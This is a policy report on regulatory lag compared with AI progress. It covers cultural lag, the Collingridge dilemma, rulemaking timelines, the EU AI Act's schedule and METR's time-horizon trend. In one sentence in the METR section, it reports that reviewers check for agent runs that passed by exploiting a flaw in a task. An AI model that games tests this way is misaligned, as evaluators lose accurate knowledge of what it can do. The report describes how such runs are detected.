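# The pacing problem: how slow regulation compares with fast AI progress

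## What are the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma?

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve significantly from one month to the next, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The systems that lawmakers studied at the start may be out of date by the time the law takes effect.

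*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws a sharper contrast, between international negotiations that take years and AI "iteration cycles" of months or even weeks. This is a slightly different comparison, because a company can release a new version every few weeks without much change in what the system can do. The rate of release may therefore overstate the rate of improvement.

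Discussions of the pacing problem usually also mention an older idea, the Collingridge dilemma. Under this dilemma, a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. The dilemma and the pacing problem are separate, though some writers treat them as the same, and solving one may not solve the other.

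### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The worry is at least a century old. In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn called the problem cultural lag. He argued that a society's material conditions (its factories, machines and raw materials) tend to change first, and that the customs, laws and governments through which people live with those conditions catch up later, sometimes after many years.

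Ogburn's most detailed example was compensation for injured workers in the United States. Before machine industry, workplace accidents were rare, and the common law of negligence handled them fairly well by letting the injured person sue whoever was at fault. Factories and railways made accidents much more common, while the courts gave employers strong defences. An employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk on taking the job, had also been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Most states passed laws that paid injured workers almost automatically only in the 1910s. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century.

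Some of his explanations for the delay are mundane. Most state legislatures met only every two years, often for short sessions. Injured workers felt the need for a new law, but society as a whole had to pass it, and many people had no stake in the matter or would have to pay for it.

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how Ogburn's hypothesis fared, reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective. The criticism has merit, because measuring a lag requires someone to decide when the law should have changed, and that is partly a political judgement. Ogburn acknowledged some of this difficulty when he conceded that many proposed reforms are bad ideas, so the absence of a reform does not prove that the law is lagging.

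The modern name became established with *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection of essays that brought together lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, later defined the problem in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (ASU News, 2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

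In his own chapter in the volume, Marchant gives two causes of the pacing problem. First, he argues that legislators write laws as if technology and society stood still. His example is American air pollution law. Congress tied the deadlines for cleaning up the air to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Second, he argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades.

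*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that lawmakers should not try to keep up with technology, because general rules on fraud, contract and injury already cover new inventions and judges can adapt them case by case. It is right that new technologies don't arrive in a legal vacuum, but Ogburn's example suggests that adapting general rules is not always enough. The common law always covered factory accidents, and judges and legislatures adapted it, yet in samples from New York and Pennsylvania, between a quarter and a third of the families of married men killed at work received nothing.

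### The information problem and the power problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out his dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Later writers call its two halves the information problem and the power problem.

The information problem comes early in a technology's life. The technology is still taking shape, and many of its effects appear only when many people use it and arrange their lives and businesses around it. Regulators could easily change its course at this stage, but they do not know which change to ask for. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes Collingridge as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

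The power problem comes later, when the harms are visible but change has become slow and expensive because companies have invested, customers depend on the product, and other systems connect to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's argument, explains that resistance to regulation is predictable because an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. The people who would lose from regulation therefore realize it well before those who would gain.

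Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma, though writers often cite it as proof that control is hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers quote the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which concerns ways around it. For instance, he recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct without great difficulty or expense. Both remedies allow for poor foresight by making later correction easier.

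The strict version of the dilemma also fits the historical record poorly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology can be new while its dangers are familiar. A new engine still burns fuel, and chemists already know what the exhaust contains and what it does to lungs, so regulators can predict much of the harm without understanding everything about the engine. The article also lists kinds of risk that have been harder to manage, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". That is a fair description of general-purpose AI, so the successes in regulating car exhaust offer only limited reassurance about AI.

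Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma, which they call the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work; if they wait for conclusive data, society may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Collingridge's concern about acting late was that a technology becomes hard to change, whereas the evidence dilemma concerns the harm done during the wait. That harm can be irreversible even when the technology is still easy to change, and for catastrophic risks, irreversible harm is the more important worry.

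### A fast legislature would still face the dilemma

In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), the policy analyst Adam Thierer calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", with more stress on social causes and a built-in preference for early control. Both ideas describe rules that arrive after the technology has spread.

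The Collingridge dilemma is about when to act, while the pacing problem is about the speed of regulation relative to technology. If a legislature could pass and enforce any law within a day, the pacing problem would disappear, but the information problem would remain because legislators still wouldn't know what to write in a technology's first year. It is also common for regulation to be slow even when the harm is understood. Engineers understood the pollution from cars well enough, yet governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before starting to clean them up, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

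A hypothetical timetable shows how the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma interact. Suppose a technology's harms become clear four years after its launch, and after seven years it is too entrenched to change. Lawmakers then have three years to act. If a legislature needs five years instead of two, it will be too late, which is the pacing problem. Now suppose the technology spreads faster and is entrenched by year three, before anyone understands the harms. No legislature, however quick, can then act both in time and on good evidence, which is the Collingridge dilemma in its pure form.

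Faster technology can thus make both problems worse. Recent writing on AI mostly distinguishes between them in roughly this way. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, describes the Collingridge dilemma as a question of when to act. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as a separate problem that makes the dilemma worse.

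The European Union's AI Act, a broad law on AI systems, may be an example of both the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on the future of European AI governance, one participant remarked that the Act took several years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early. A law can be early compared with the evidence even if it is slow compared with the technology. Whether acting early is still wise depends on the value of waiting, not on speed alone.

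### The stages of regulatory lag

Regulatory lag, written here as L, is the time from a stated starting point, such as a warning or a proposal, until a rule applies in practice. A single number hides much about the delay, a problem economists encountered long ago with policies meant to steady the economy. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism*, a paper on the debate over those policies, quotes Milton Friedman's division of the delay into three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects.

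For regulation it helps to split the last of these, because passing a law and making it work are such different jobs. That gives four stages:

- **Noticing:** a risk exists, but the people who could act on it have not yet recognised it.
- **Deciding:** they have recognised it, and are arguing over whether to have a rule and what it should contain.
- **Implementing:** the rule is on the books, and officials are writing standards, hiring staff and waiting for the legal duties to begin.
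- **Taking effect:** the duties have begun, and companies are changing what they do.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the lag slightly differently for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. He distinguishes the time institutions need to observe the effects, the time they need to interpret them, and the time they need to respond. Separating observation from interpretation matters in practice because a labour ministry might have good figures on warehouse robots for years before anyone works out what they mean for employment.

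The stages call for different remedies. Better monitoring of AI companies would shorten the noticing stage, but it would do little to speed up a bill stuck in committee. With car exhaust, most of the delay came after the problem was noticed.

They also matter because every measured lag depends on when the clock starts. Ogburn's compensation laws show how much. Take 1915 as the end point, as he roughly did, since by the close of that year nearly all the highly industrial states had such laws in force. His own account then supports any of the following figures:

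| The clock starts when... | Year | Lag to 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial accidents become a serious problem (Ogburn's earliest date) | 1850 | 65 years |
| Industrial accidents become a serious problem (his latest date) | 1870 | 45 years |
| Germany has a working model that others could copy | 1884 | 31 years |
| The first general state laws appear | 1910 | 5 years |

All four figures describe the same reform. Someone trying to show that American government was hopelessly slow would start counting in 1850, while someone defending it would start in 1910 and point out that the laws then spread through most of the country within a decade. Both figures are accurate, but the 65 years include the noticing stage, while the five years leave out that stage and most of the deciding. A claim about how many years regulation takes means little unless it gives both the start and the end, and this is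 equally true of AI laws.

### How much can change during a lag

In 2009 Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, stated the mismatch as a kind of law, which Thierer's essay quotes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Taken literally, "exponentially" means that some quantity keeps doubling over a fixed period, called the doubling time and written T.

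The arithmetic is short. After one doubling time the quantity is twice its starting value, after two it is four times, and after three it is eight times. A lag of length L contains L/T doublings, so over the lag the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If the lag is 14 months and the doubling time is 7 months, two doublings occur and the factor is four. With a three-year lag and the same doubling time, the factor is about 35. With a three-year lag and a 4-month doubling time, it is 512.

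Only the ratio of L to T matters, so doubling the lag and halving the doubling time have the same effect, which is to square the factor. The result therefore depends on when the lag is counted from. Suppose the 14 months start at a formal proposal, and officials had spent the previous 14 months recognising the risk and deciding to propose something. If the lag is counted from the first sign of the risk, the factor is 16 instead of four. With a doubling time of 7 months, every 7 months that a government cuts from the process halves the factor, however long the process was originally.

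The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which is a strong assumption for AI. It also doesn't specify what is doubling. Computing power, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete and the number of people using it can all double, at different rates, and none of them measures danger. If an AI system becomes able to do four times as much while a rule is being prepared, the rule might arrive after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, or years before the system could cause one.

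To work out how much protection is lost when a rule comes L months late, we therefore need to know more than the growth factor 2^(L/T), even when that factor is large. We also need to know how the chance of catastrophe changes during the delay, and how much of that chance the rule would have removed had it applied from the start.

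## How long does it take to make a rule and put it into force?

Average times for ordinary laws and regulations mostly fall between one and eight years. They vary partly because some institutions are much slower than others, but a good deal of the variation comes from how researchers measure the time.

### Ordinary lags in the EU and the United States

In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on the text. The law passes at first reading if they agree at the first attempt, and otherwise goes to a second reading. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that laws completed in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term took an average of 17 months at first reading and 39 months at second reading. The averages for the previous term were almost the same, at 18 and 39 months. These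 figures don't include the months or years between a law's completion and the date when people must obey it.

In the United States, Congress passes statutes, but federal agencies write most of the detailed rules. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and then publishes a final rule that responds to them. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traced 16 significant rules finished between January 2006 and May 2008. They took just over four years on average from the start of the agency's work to final publication, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, averaged just over one year, while the four from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven. These averages are rough because they cover only four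 rules per agency, and GAO warned that its sample did not represent all agencies or all rules.

Workplace safety rules are among the slowest to make. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covered the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, nearly eight years, from the first public sign that OSHA was working on a standard to the final version. The times ranged from 15 months to about 19 years.

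A study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a much lower figure. It covered 361 US rules from 2005 to 2014, each with an economic effect of $100 million or more. It measured the time from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of planned rules, to its final publication. The median was 401 days, or about 13 months. Almost half the rules took less than a year, while 40 took more than five years.

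*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) measured the time from proposal to final rule for about 2,800 proposals that the US Department of the Interior published between 1950 and 1990. Of the rules it proposed before 1976 and eventually issued, the department finished about 90% within a year. For later proposals, that share fell to about 65%, and the department took roughly two years to finish 90%.

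| Source | Rules counted | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliamentary Research Service | EU laws agreed at first reading, 2019–2024 | Commission's proposal | End of the legislative procedure | Mean 17 months |
| European Parliamentary Research Service | EU laws agreed at second reading, 2019–2024 | Commission's proposal | End of the legislative procedure | Mean 39 months |
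| GAO (2009) | 16 significant US rules, 2006–2008 | Agency begins work, by its own estimate | Final rule published | Mean just over 4 years |
| GAO (2012) | 58 US workplace safety standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | Final rule published | Mean 93 months |
| Cato Institute | 361 major US rules, 2005–2014 | First entry in the Unified Agenda | Final rule published | Median 401 days |
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department rules, 1976–1990 | Proposed rule | Final rule published | 65% within a year |

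### Why the figures differ

How long a rule seems to take depends most on where the count starts. GAO's 58 workplace standards took 93 months from the first public sign of work, but only 39 months from the formal proposal. In GAO's sample of 16 rules, preparing the proposal usually took at least as long as everything that came after it. Even that probably understates the early work, because officials told GAO that staff sometimes spent years on an issue before the rulemaking officially began. Counting from the proposal therefore leaves out the noticing stage and much of the deciding stage.

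The kind of average matters as well. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, used the same Unified Agenda as the Cato study and found that economically significant rules took 2.4 years on average, about twice Cato's figure. The two studies cover different years, but much of the gap is probably because Public Citizen reported a mean and Cato a median. A few very slow rules can raise the mean well above the median, which describes a typical rule. If nine rules take one year each and a tenth takes 14 years, the median is one year and the mean is 2.3 years.

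Cato's figure of 13 months is probably too optimistic for AI, partly because of the mix of rules it covers. In Cato's data, the agency that runs the big public health insurance programmes needed just over a year for its median rule. The air pollution office of the Environmental Protection Agency typically needed two and a half years, and OSHA's four rules averaged a decade. Many of the health insurance rules update payments that the agency revises every year. A first rule on dangerous AI capabilities would be more like the pollution and workplace rules, because the subject would be new, the evidence would be contested and the companies would be inclined to resist.

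Both sides in this argument also have policy goals. Public Citizen wants agencies to issue protections faster, while Cato's study concludes that agencies face too few barriers. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accused Public Citizen of excluding data and inventing arbitrary timelines in a report on rules from the last months of a presidency. Such disputes are hard to settle because the records are poor. GAO had to rely on agencies' best estimates of when they had started work on the 16 rules it studied.

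All the US figures end when the final rule is published. By law, a major rule normally cannot take effect for another 60 days, and companies often get longer than that to comply.

### Averages leave out the rules that never arrive

An average lag counts only finished rules, so it understates an agency's delays while a long-running rule is still pending. GAO's 93-month average for OSHA left out the standard for silica dust, which scars the lungs, because OSHA had been working on it since 1997 but had not yet issued a final rule. OSHA completed the standard in 2016, after more than 19 years. Public Citizen reports that OSHA estimated it would save more than 500 lives a year.

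This selection effect is modest for agency rules that reach a formal proposal. Yackee and Yackee found that the Interior Department completed about 88% of its proposals, both before and after 1976. They could not observe rules that officials abandoned before proposing them.

Figures for how long AI bills take to become law cover only a small fraction of the bills introduced. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analysed all US AI-related bills introduced from 2017 to 2025 and found that only 4.23% reached any terminal outcome. If terminal outcomes include defeats and vetoes, the share that became law is smaller. The paper links the stalling to committees that never take up a bill, the difficulty of coordinating many sponsors, and lawmakers' more limited expertise than the industry's.

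State legislatures have done somewhat better. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, and 14 of them (about 7%) became law that year, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) counts 121 state bills and resolutions from 2019 to 2021, of which 17 (14%) passed.

Suppose legislators introduce 100 bills, of which five pass after 18 months each and the rest die. The average lag of 18 months is accurate for the bills that passed, but a newly introduced bill will most likely never take effect.

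The 4.23% figure is calculated per bill, so it doesn't measure the chance that a country gets an AI law. Legislators introduce many overlapping bills, some only to make a point, and one bill that passes can include the contents of a dozen that failed. It would be more useful to count how many of the AI risks that legislators tried to address in 2020 had a binding rule five years later.

### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

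The EU's AI Act passed, so it is one of the few AI bills whose lag can be measured. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, gives the later dates.

| Event | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| EU publishes the final text | July 2024 | 39 |
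| Bans on certain AI practices begin | February 2025 | 46 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 52 |
| Most other rules and enforcement begin | August 2026 | 64 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | December 2027 | 80 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin | August 2028 | 88 |

The original proposal centered on high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services, as well as AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Companies that sell these systems will not have to meet the Act's main requirements until six years and eight months after the proposal.

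Parliament and Council agreed on the Act at first reading, but it took 39 months to reach publication. That is more than twice the average for first-reading laws and about average for laws that need a second reading. The legislative stage makes up slightly less than half of the 80 months, and the other 41 months come after publication, in the implementing stage.

The 52 months in the table overstate the lag for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because the Commission's proposal had no chapter on them. Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations. The duties took effect in August 2025, but without fines for the companies that make these models, and enforcement began a year later.

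#### The missing standards

Much of the delay after publication comes from technical standards. A harmonised standard describes how a company can meet a legal requirement, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Without the standard, the company has to work out for itself what counts as, for example, adequate risk management, and the regulator may disagree.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then missed an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request, while the others were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points companies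 to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the same presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

#### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems. The duties would instead begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates. The new date for stand-alone systems is 16 months later than the original. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, the EU will again have to either enforce the duties without them or postpone.

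The EU adopted this amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. The Parliament voted on 16 June, according to its legislative record, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to both Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Council's announcement as republished by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The Parliament's briefing gives 29 May as the adoption date, which is almost certainly a mistake because the Parliament had not yet voted. The regulation is dated 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July.

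Some high-risk systems can remain exempt even after the duties begin in December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas, a company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before then can go on selling that type and model without meeting the duties, provided that the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. The exemption has no end date for systems that stay the same, but it will matter less if companies redesign their systems often, as is likely with AI.

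### How fast governments can move

The amendment went from proposal to publication in eight months, less than half the average for a first-reading law. Parliament and Council had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the original high-risk duties would have started. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on their May 2026 deal, noted that they intended to meet this deadline, and they did so with about a week to spare. The work was also quicker because postponing a duty is much easier than designing one. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only gave itself more time and left the Act's real faults in place.

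#### Rules without prior notice

US agencies can skip the proposal when they have "good cause", such as an emergency, or when a statute allows it. They can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies issued 128 major rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, about 11% of all major rules in that period. Agencies issued between two and ten of these in ordinary years, but 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. The increase was mostly because of COVID-19, which accounted for 55 of the 128 rules.

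These 55 rules show that a government under pressure can write binding rules very quickly, but they are a poor model for AI regulation. Thirty of them implemented a single loan programme for small businesses, the Paycheck Protection Program, and Congress had expressly told the agency to skip the usual notice and comment. People seldom sue to block generous government loans, but companies are more likely to go to court over a rule that restricts what they may build.

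OSHA can issue emergency standards for urgent dangers at work, but GAO reported in 2012 that the agency had not done so since 1983 because it found it difficult to assemble the evidence the statute requires. When OSHA used this power in November 2021 to make large employers require vaccination or regular testing for COVID-19, the Supreme Court blocked the rule within about ten weeks.

Export controls can be made quickly and still restrict companies. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on the remote use of advanced AI chips, which Chinese companies had been using through data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster that month, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November. The lag is much longer if measured from when Chinese companies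 began renting chips this way.

#### The ban on nudification apps

The EU also showed in 2026 that it can ban an AI practice within a year. Around the New Year, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, turned ordinary photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images and posted large numbers of them on the social network X. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not cover such images. The Council and Parliament added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026 and agreed on a text in May. From 2 December 2026 it was illegal in the EU to supply AI systems for making such images without the person's consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and applies to providers whose systems foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards.

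About 11 months separate the scandal from the ban's application. Several things made this speed possible. A bill on AI was already moving through the institutions and had to pass by August, so the ban did not need its own procedure. The harm was obvious, and hardly anyone was willing to defend the practice in public. The ban also did not have to wait for anyone to write a technical standard.

The count to December 2026 is seven and a half years if it starts in June 2019, when DeepNude, an app that altered photographs of women to make them look naked, caused an outcry. The 11 months cover only the time after the EU decided that the matter was urgent.

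#### Existing powers

The quickest response may need no new rule. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation begun that summer. According to Axios, the agency was using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. Congress did not have to pass a law, so the agency could decide to act on its own.

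OSHA does something similar when it has no specific standard. The law that created it requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In 2009 the agency had no standard on crowds, so it used this general duty against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed one of its workers to death.

Existing powers have limits. A subpoena obtains documents and testimony, but it does not by itself change what a company does. The FTC can act only within a mandate that Congress wrote long before modern AI, and that mandate may not cover dangers that involve neither deception nor unfair treatment of consumers. For harms it does cover, however, measuring lag from the introduction of a new bill will make the government look slower than it is.

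### Political will or procedure?

There is decent evidence that lag is a matter of political will rather than procedure. The Cato Institute points to two big laws of 2010, the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the Dodd-Frank Act on finance. By the end of 2012, agencies had issued 61 major final rules under them, through the same system that supposedly takes many years. However, Cato counted only finished rules, and agencies missed many of Dodd-Frank's other deadlines.

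GAO's workplace data are a better test because they compare rules within one agency. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took about 55 months on average, which implies that the other 49 took about 100. The timetables seem to have cut the time almost in half, though part of the reduction may have come from statutes that exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

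Adam Finkel, who once ran OSHA's work on health standards, said in *Road to rulemaking*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, that he could not name a step the agency ought to drop, and he accused its leaders of a "failure of will". An OSHA spokesperson disagreed and blamed growing demands for evidence and procedure.

According to the ossification thesis in US law, courts, presidents and Congress have placed so many procedural requirements on agencies since the 1970s that rulemaking has become slow and rigid. Yackee and Yackee tested this thesis and found mixed support. The Interior Department became slower at making rules after 1975, as the thesis predicts, but it still finished most rules within a year, and fewer than 1% took five years or more. In an earlier study of rules from across the federal government between 1983 and 2006, they found that rules subject to extra procedural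 requirements did not take significantly longer than rules without them.

This evidence against ossification is weaker than it may look, because both studies measure time only from the proposal. If agencies respond to demanding procedures by preparing more carefully before they propose a rule, neither study includes that delay. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge this weakness in their study. The gap is serious because GAO found that the stage before the proposal usually takes at least as long as the stage after it.

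Other comparisons suggest that procedural steps slow rulemaking, though none is conclusive. The SEC, whose rules did not go through White House review at the time, had by far the shortest average in GAO's 2009 sample, but that average is based on four rules. Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took 4.4 years when the agency first published an advance notice asking for views, twice as long as rules without that step. Agencies probably choose this step for rules they already expect to be difficult, so the notice itself may explain only part of the difference.

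The AI Act's standards fit neither explanation well. The Commission wanted them, asked for them early, and renewed the request when the deadline passed. It still lacked finished technical work that a large group of experts could agree on. A government can shorten a consultation by decree, but a decree can't speed up the work of deciding how to test whether a hiring system is accurate enough.

On balance, political will explains much of the difference in speed between rules made under the same procedure, and it matters most in the deciding stage. Some procedures require more political will than others. A popular ban can pass in almost any system within a year, while a contested rule in which the government is only moderately interested may take five or ten years. Political will helps much less in the implementing stage, which depends on expertise that the government may lack.

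For AI, this means that the lag after a visible catastrophe would probably be short, at least for a simple prohibition. But a rule meant to prevent the catastrophe has to be made beforehand, when the harm is still a forecast and the public is thinking about other things, and it would be unwise to expect the same speed then.

### What speed costs

When the government makes a rule quickly, it usually hears from fewer people and does less analysis before it acts. In GAO's 2026 data, 33% of the interim final rules for COVID-19 relief reported their expected economic effects, compared with 93% of interim final rules from before and after the public health emergency.

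Most of the gap comes from the small-business loan programme, whose purpose was to pay out money before businesses failed. None of its 30 rules reported economic effects. Of the other 25 COVID-19 rules, 18 (72%) did, which is still a clear drop.

Agencies can ask for comments after issuing a rule, and they did so for 115 of the 116 interim final rules that GAO examined. They received comments on 109. But 64 of the 116 had not led to a later final rule by the time of GAO's review, so anyone who pointed out a flaw in one of those may have had no reply.

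Slower procedure does seem to make agencies explain their rules more fully. Yackee and Yackee counted the words in the National Park Service's rules and found that the average final rule grew from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 afterwards, partly because the agency now had to answer comments. In 1959 it dealt with the public's views on a rule for two national parks in a single sentence, without saying what they were. By 1986 it was writing nearly 6,000 words in reply to comments on signs and structures in one Washington park. Some of that is surely padding meant for judges, but a company or a citizen can check and challenge a reasoned reply more easily than a single sentence.

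Speed can also make a rule easier to undo. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of export controls on advanced chips, as an interim final rule. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the next administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it had taken effect. A study that measured only the time to publication would count it as one of the fastest AI rules in the world, although no company ever had to comply with it.

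## How fast do AI capabilities grow, and what does a doubling time measure?

The best-known figures for the speed of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months.

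*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Critics mostly accept that the line on the chart rises steeply, but they disagree with METR's admirers about what the vertical axis measures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

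METR begins by timing skilled professionals on a set of tasks. For most of 2026 the set had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from looking up a fact to projects that take more than a day. METR pays the professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable human times, according to Nguyen and Fithian, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

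METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model combined with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the task.

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR assumes that this decline follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. If p is the agent's chance of success and t is the length of the task in minutes, the curve is

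ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable agent has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. The left side is zero at 50% success, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. The 50% time horizon is then 2^7, or 128 minutes. For 80% success, the left side is about 1.39, and the time horizon drops to about 26 minutes. Both numbers describe the same model on the same tasks, so a time horizon means little without a success rate.

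Finally, METR plots the leading models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use the release dates earlier, so the method does not build exponential growth into the results.

A two-hour time horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would. The success rate is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

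If a model has a 50% success rate, someone who wants to misuse it can try again after a failure, but repeated attempts help less than they would if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from METR's curve if the runs were independent.

### From seven months to 3.6

In January 2026 METR published a revision, which expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time depended on both the tasks and the starting year:

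| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row is the "seven months" of the original paper. That row's figure for the new tasks still uses old estimates for models from before 2023, because METR did not retest those models.

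This doubling time, like regulatory lag, depends heavily on the starting date. On the new tasks, the time horizon grows by a factor of less than four a year when measured from 2019, and by a factor of 17 a year when measured from 2024. Progress seems to have sped up, so the later starting dates are probably a better guide to the present, but they include fewer models, which makes the trend less certain. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days.

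The drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days came mostly from changing the tasks. On the new set, the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different quantity.

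The new set of tasks was soon too easy. It had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice the figure for the previous leader, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the test could no longer distinguish a very good model from an extraordinary one.

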